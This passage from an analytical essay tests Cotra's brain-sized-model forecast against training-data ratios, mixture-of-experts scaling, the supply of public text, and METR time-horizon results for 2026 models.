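The table gives the ratio for several models with published figures. Some are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token, so the table lists those active parameters separately. The figures from Chinchilla to Kimi K2 come from an Epoch AI dataset. The 2026 ratios are calculated from the sizes and token counts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which all describe models that anyone can download.

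| Model | Date | Parameters, billions (active) | Tokens, trillions | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 20 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 | 0.38 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 | 2 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 39 |
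| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 (37) | 14.8 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 (32) | 15.5 | 16 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 (49) | 33 | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 (13) | 32 | 113 | 2,460 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | October 2026 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | November 2026 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 4,670 | 4,670 |

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of data to active parameters in downloadable language models has grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

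Over-training makes most of these ratios a poor test of the rules for data. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is a better test because Meta used its own scaling experiments to choose a size close to compute-optimal for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model that large, Finnveden's replica of Cotra's prior gives 78 billion tokens, the formula in Cotra's video-game example gives 3.3 trillion, and 20 tokens per parameter gives 8.1 trillion. Meta used 15.6 trillion. Czech and colleagues' correction to Meta's method would lower the best ratio of tokens to parameters from 39 to about 15, which is still above both versions of the old rule. Meta extrapolated from much smaller runs, so its choice doesn't prove that 405 billion parameters was the best size, but it had good reason to get the ratio right before using that much compute.

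### Why developers over-train

The compute-optimal split counts only the cost of training, but developers also have to pay to run their models. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so if users put T tokens through a model over its lifetime, the total cost is

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

A smaller model trained on more tokens can reach the same loss. It takes more compute to train but less to process each token afterwards. The table shows this tradeoff for three models with the same loss as Chinchilla, calculated with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues.

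| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Cheaper overall than the 70-billion model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion tokens of use |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 24 trillion tokens of use |

Matching Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size would take 30% more training compute, but running the model would take half as much. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day would make up for the extra training compute in under three days. Halving the model again would multiply the training compute by another factor of four, and a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text.

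The table relies on the loss formula at ratios far above 20, where the Chinchilla experiments had less data. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested that range with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at ratios from 5 to 640. The loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate at every ratio, and a higher ratio only raised the loss for a given amount of compute. They used small experiments to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the experiments.

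Cotra's rule for data leaves out the cost of running the model. That cost matters a great deal for a transformative model, since she assumes that many copies of it will be at work. It gives developers an incentive to train models smaller than the compute-optimal size. The incentive is stronger for reasoning models, which generate more tokens per task because they write out long chains of thought before they answer.

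### Mixture-of-experts models

A standard ("dense") language model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gating function sends each token to a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main way that production systems separate a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it. However, such models are harder to serve because the experts receive uneven numbers of tokens.

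The compute a model uses per token depends on its active parameters, the ones it uses to process that token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) uses the standard 6 FLOP per parameter in training, but counts only the active ones. Cotra's forecast converts running cost to parameter count by assuming 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, which can fail when only some parameters are active. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. That comes to 0.07 FLOP per parameter per token, well below her range.

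Suppose a language model uses Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and processes about 4.7 tokens in that second. A dense model would have around 10¹⁵ parameters, while one as sparse as Kimi K3 would have nearly 3 × 10¹⁶. Both need the same compute to run, so a forecaster can't determine from the brain's computation which N to put into the scaling law. If the data requirement is proportional to total parameters, the sparse model needs 27 times as many training tokens as the dense one and 27 times the training compute.

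Scaling studies of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models agree that sparser models should be trained on more tokens per active parameter, but they don't give a single replacement for the figure of 20. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that as the number of experts rises, the optimal model for a fixed compute budget has fewer active parameters and is trained on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) varied sparsity at five compute budgets. Greater sparsity raised the optimal number of total parameters, lowered the optimal number of active parameters, and lowered the achievable loss at every budget. So part of the rise in tokens per active parameter since 2022 is a change in the optimum, and only the rest is over-training.

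The exponent seems less in doubt than the ratio of data to parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) recommends increasing data and active parameters together, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for dense models. It argues that adding experts can change the scaling law's constants without changing its exponents.

How sparse a model should be is also unsettled. For a fixed total size, *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the theoretically best share of active parameters at 40% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 22% for one with 671 billion. Developers activate a much smaller share, such as 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 and 3% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Near the optimum, activating more parameters brings smaller gains but keeps adding compute, so developers who pay for that compute activate less than the optimal share.

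In the largest downloadable models, the ratio of tokens to total parameters has stayed close to 20. This is probably a coincidence, because DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on almost the same amount of text, and their ratios are 21 and 113. Developers also plan in the opposite order from Cotra. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters. Its developers started from the compute they had, 512 Nvidia processors for about 70 days, and then used scaling principles for mixture-of-experts models to choose a design that fitted.

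### Is there enough text?

Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁵ training tokens, nearly 200 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro.

A brain-sized model would also need more usable text than people have written in public. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already accounts for discarding poor text and training on the rest several times. The model would need about 20 times the central figure and six times the top of the range. The refitted Chinchilla constants lower the requirement to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is still 12 times the central figure.

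At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens is the right amount of data for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Once a developer has run out of text, adding parameters is the only way to lower the loss further under the formula. With 300 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives an excess loss of 0.023 for the 15-trillion-parameter model and 0.015 for a brain-sized model, which would take 20 times as much compute to train. A shortage of text could therefore eventually push developers back towards larger models, even though larger models cost more to run.

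Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to about four times was nearly as good as training on new text. After that, each pass added less, and their fitted formula implies that even unlimited repetition is worth at most about 16 times the original text. To reach 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens that way, a developer would need almost 400 trillion tokens of good, distinct text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens before any filtering. The models tested in this research were also small. The largest had about 9 billion parameters in Muennighoff's study and 520 million in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026).

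Developers can also get more out of each token by using better or synthetic text. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* lists several cases. OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, matches Alibaba's Qwen3-32B after training on about a sixth of the tokens. FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages, is about eight times as efficient per token as its unfiltered counterpart. BeyondWeb, a project that used a language model to rephrase web documents, reports 7.7 times faster training.

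An eightfold gain would cut the brain-sized model's requirement to about 800 trillion tokens, which is within the range for the stock of text. But filtering discards text, so it shrinks the stock while raising its quality. Rephrasing avoids that problem, and developers already do it on a large scale. Arcee, an American company, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, which it trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. However, a rephrased page contains mostly the same information as the original, and nobody has shown that such text can replace thousands of trillions of new tokens.

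A model trained with reinforcement learning generates its own data, and this training can improve a model without making it bigger. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, Moonshot started from K3, kept its size, and added large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, along with changes that let the model process long inputs more efficiently. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Kimi's net improvement over the average model rose from 0.9% to 5.1% on Agent Arena, which scores AI agents using real users' sessions.

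This works best where a program can check the answer. When Epoch AI checked whether AI capabilities were improving faster, the three measures that showed acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Work that is slow or hard to score may benefit less, and such work includes much of what Cotra expected a transformative model to do.

### How large are the models of 2026?

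Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the best evidence comes from open models and estimates of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If xAI had used all of that compute for pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 4 would have about 2 trillion active parameters. The figure would be smaller if xAI trained on more tokens per parameter or used much of the compute for reinforcement learning.

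| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per subjective second | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 1.75 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² | 3 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 × 10¹² | 1.04 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not published | 2 × 10¹² (estimate) | 2 × 10¹³ (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |
| Cotra's brain-sized model | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10³¹ (2020 short-horizon median) |

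The estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro leaves out reinforcement learning and assumes that Moonshot, which hasn't disclosed its token count, used as much text as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. The running costs assume 4.7 tokens per subjective second.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses fewer parameters on each token than GPT-3 did, but it can work through long programming jobs that GPT-3 could not have begun. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents using a computer's command line, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That result somewhat overstates its standing, since it ranked thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena. Still, the computing power needed to run it is 1/10,000 of Cotra's figure and about a tenth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

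The evaluation group METR measures the strongest public models by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

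In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software "much too conservative". METR's 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with her guess.

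A model that reasons at length uses far more compute on a task than a single pass does, so a defender of the brain-sized premise could say that compute per token is the wrong comparison. But a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to process about 470 million tokens to use 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about what a brain performs in 27 hours at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

These models may also have made up for their small size with data, as the argument for a smaller network predicted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 9,000 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads in 50 years. People still need far fewer examples than these models do to learn a new skill, so size may matter more for learning quickly than for acquiring a lot of knowledge.

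The strongest reply is that no system has yet met Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, and the small size of weaker models doesn't refute a forecast about the model that would make it do so. METR's own results show abilities that current models still lack. In the same November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

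That reply is weaker than it was in 2022, when Cotra decided that automating most of AI research would be enough. METR has estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took the estimate as a reason to expect that, some time in 2027, there will be an AI that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

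If a model with 2 or 3 trillion parameters becomes transformative, its size will be below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters that Cotra considered plausible. A developer could train a model of that size on existing text.
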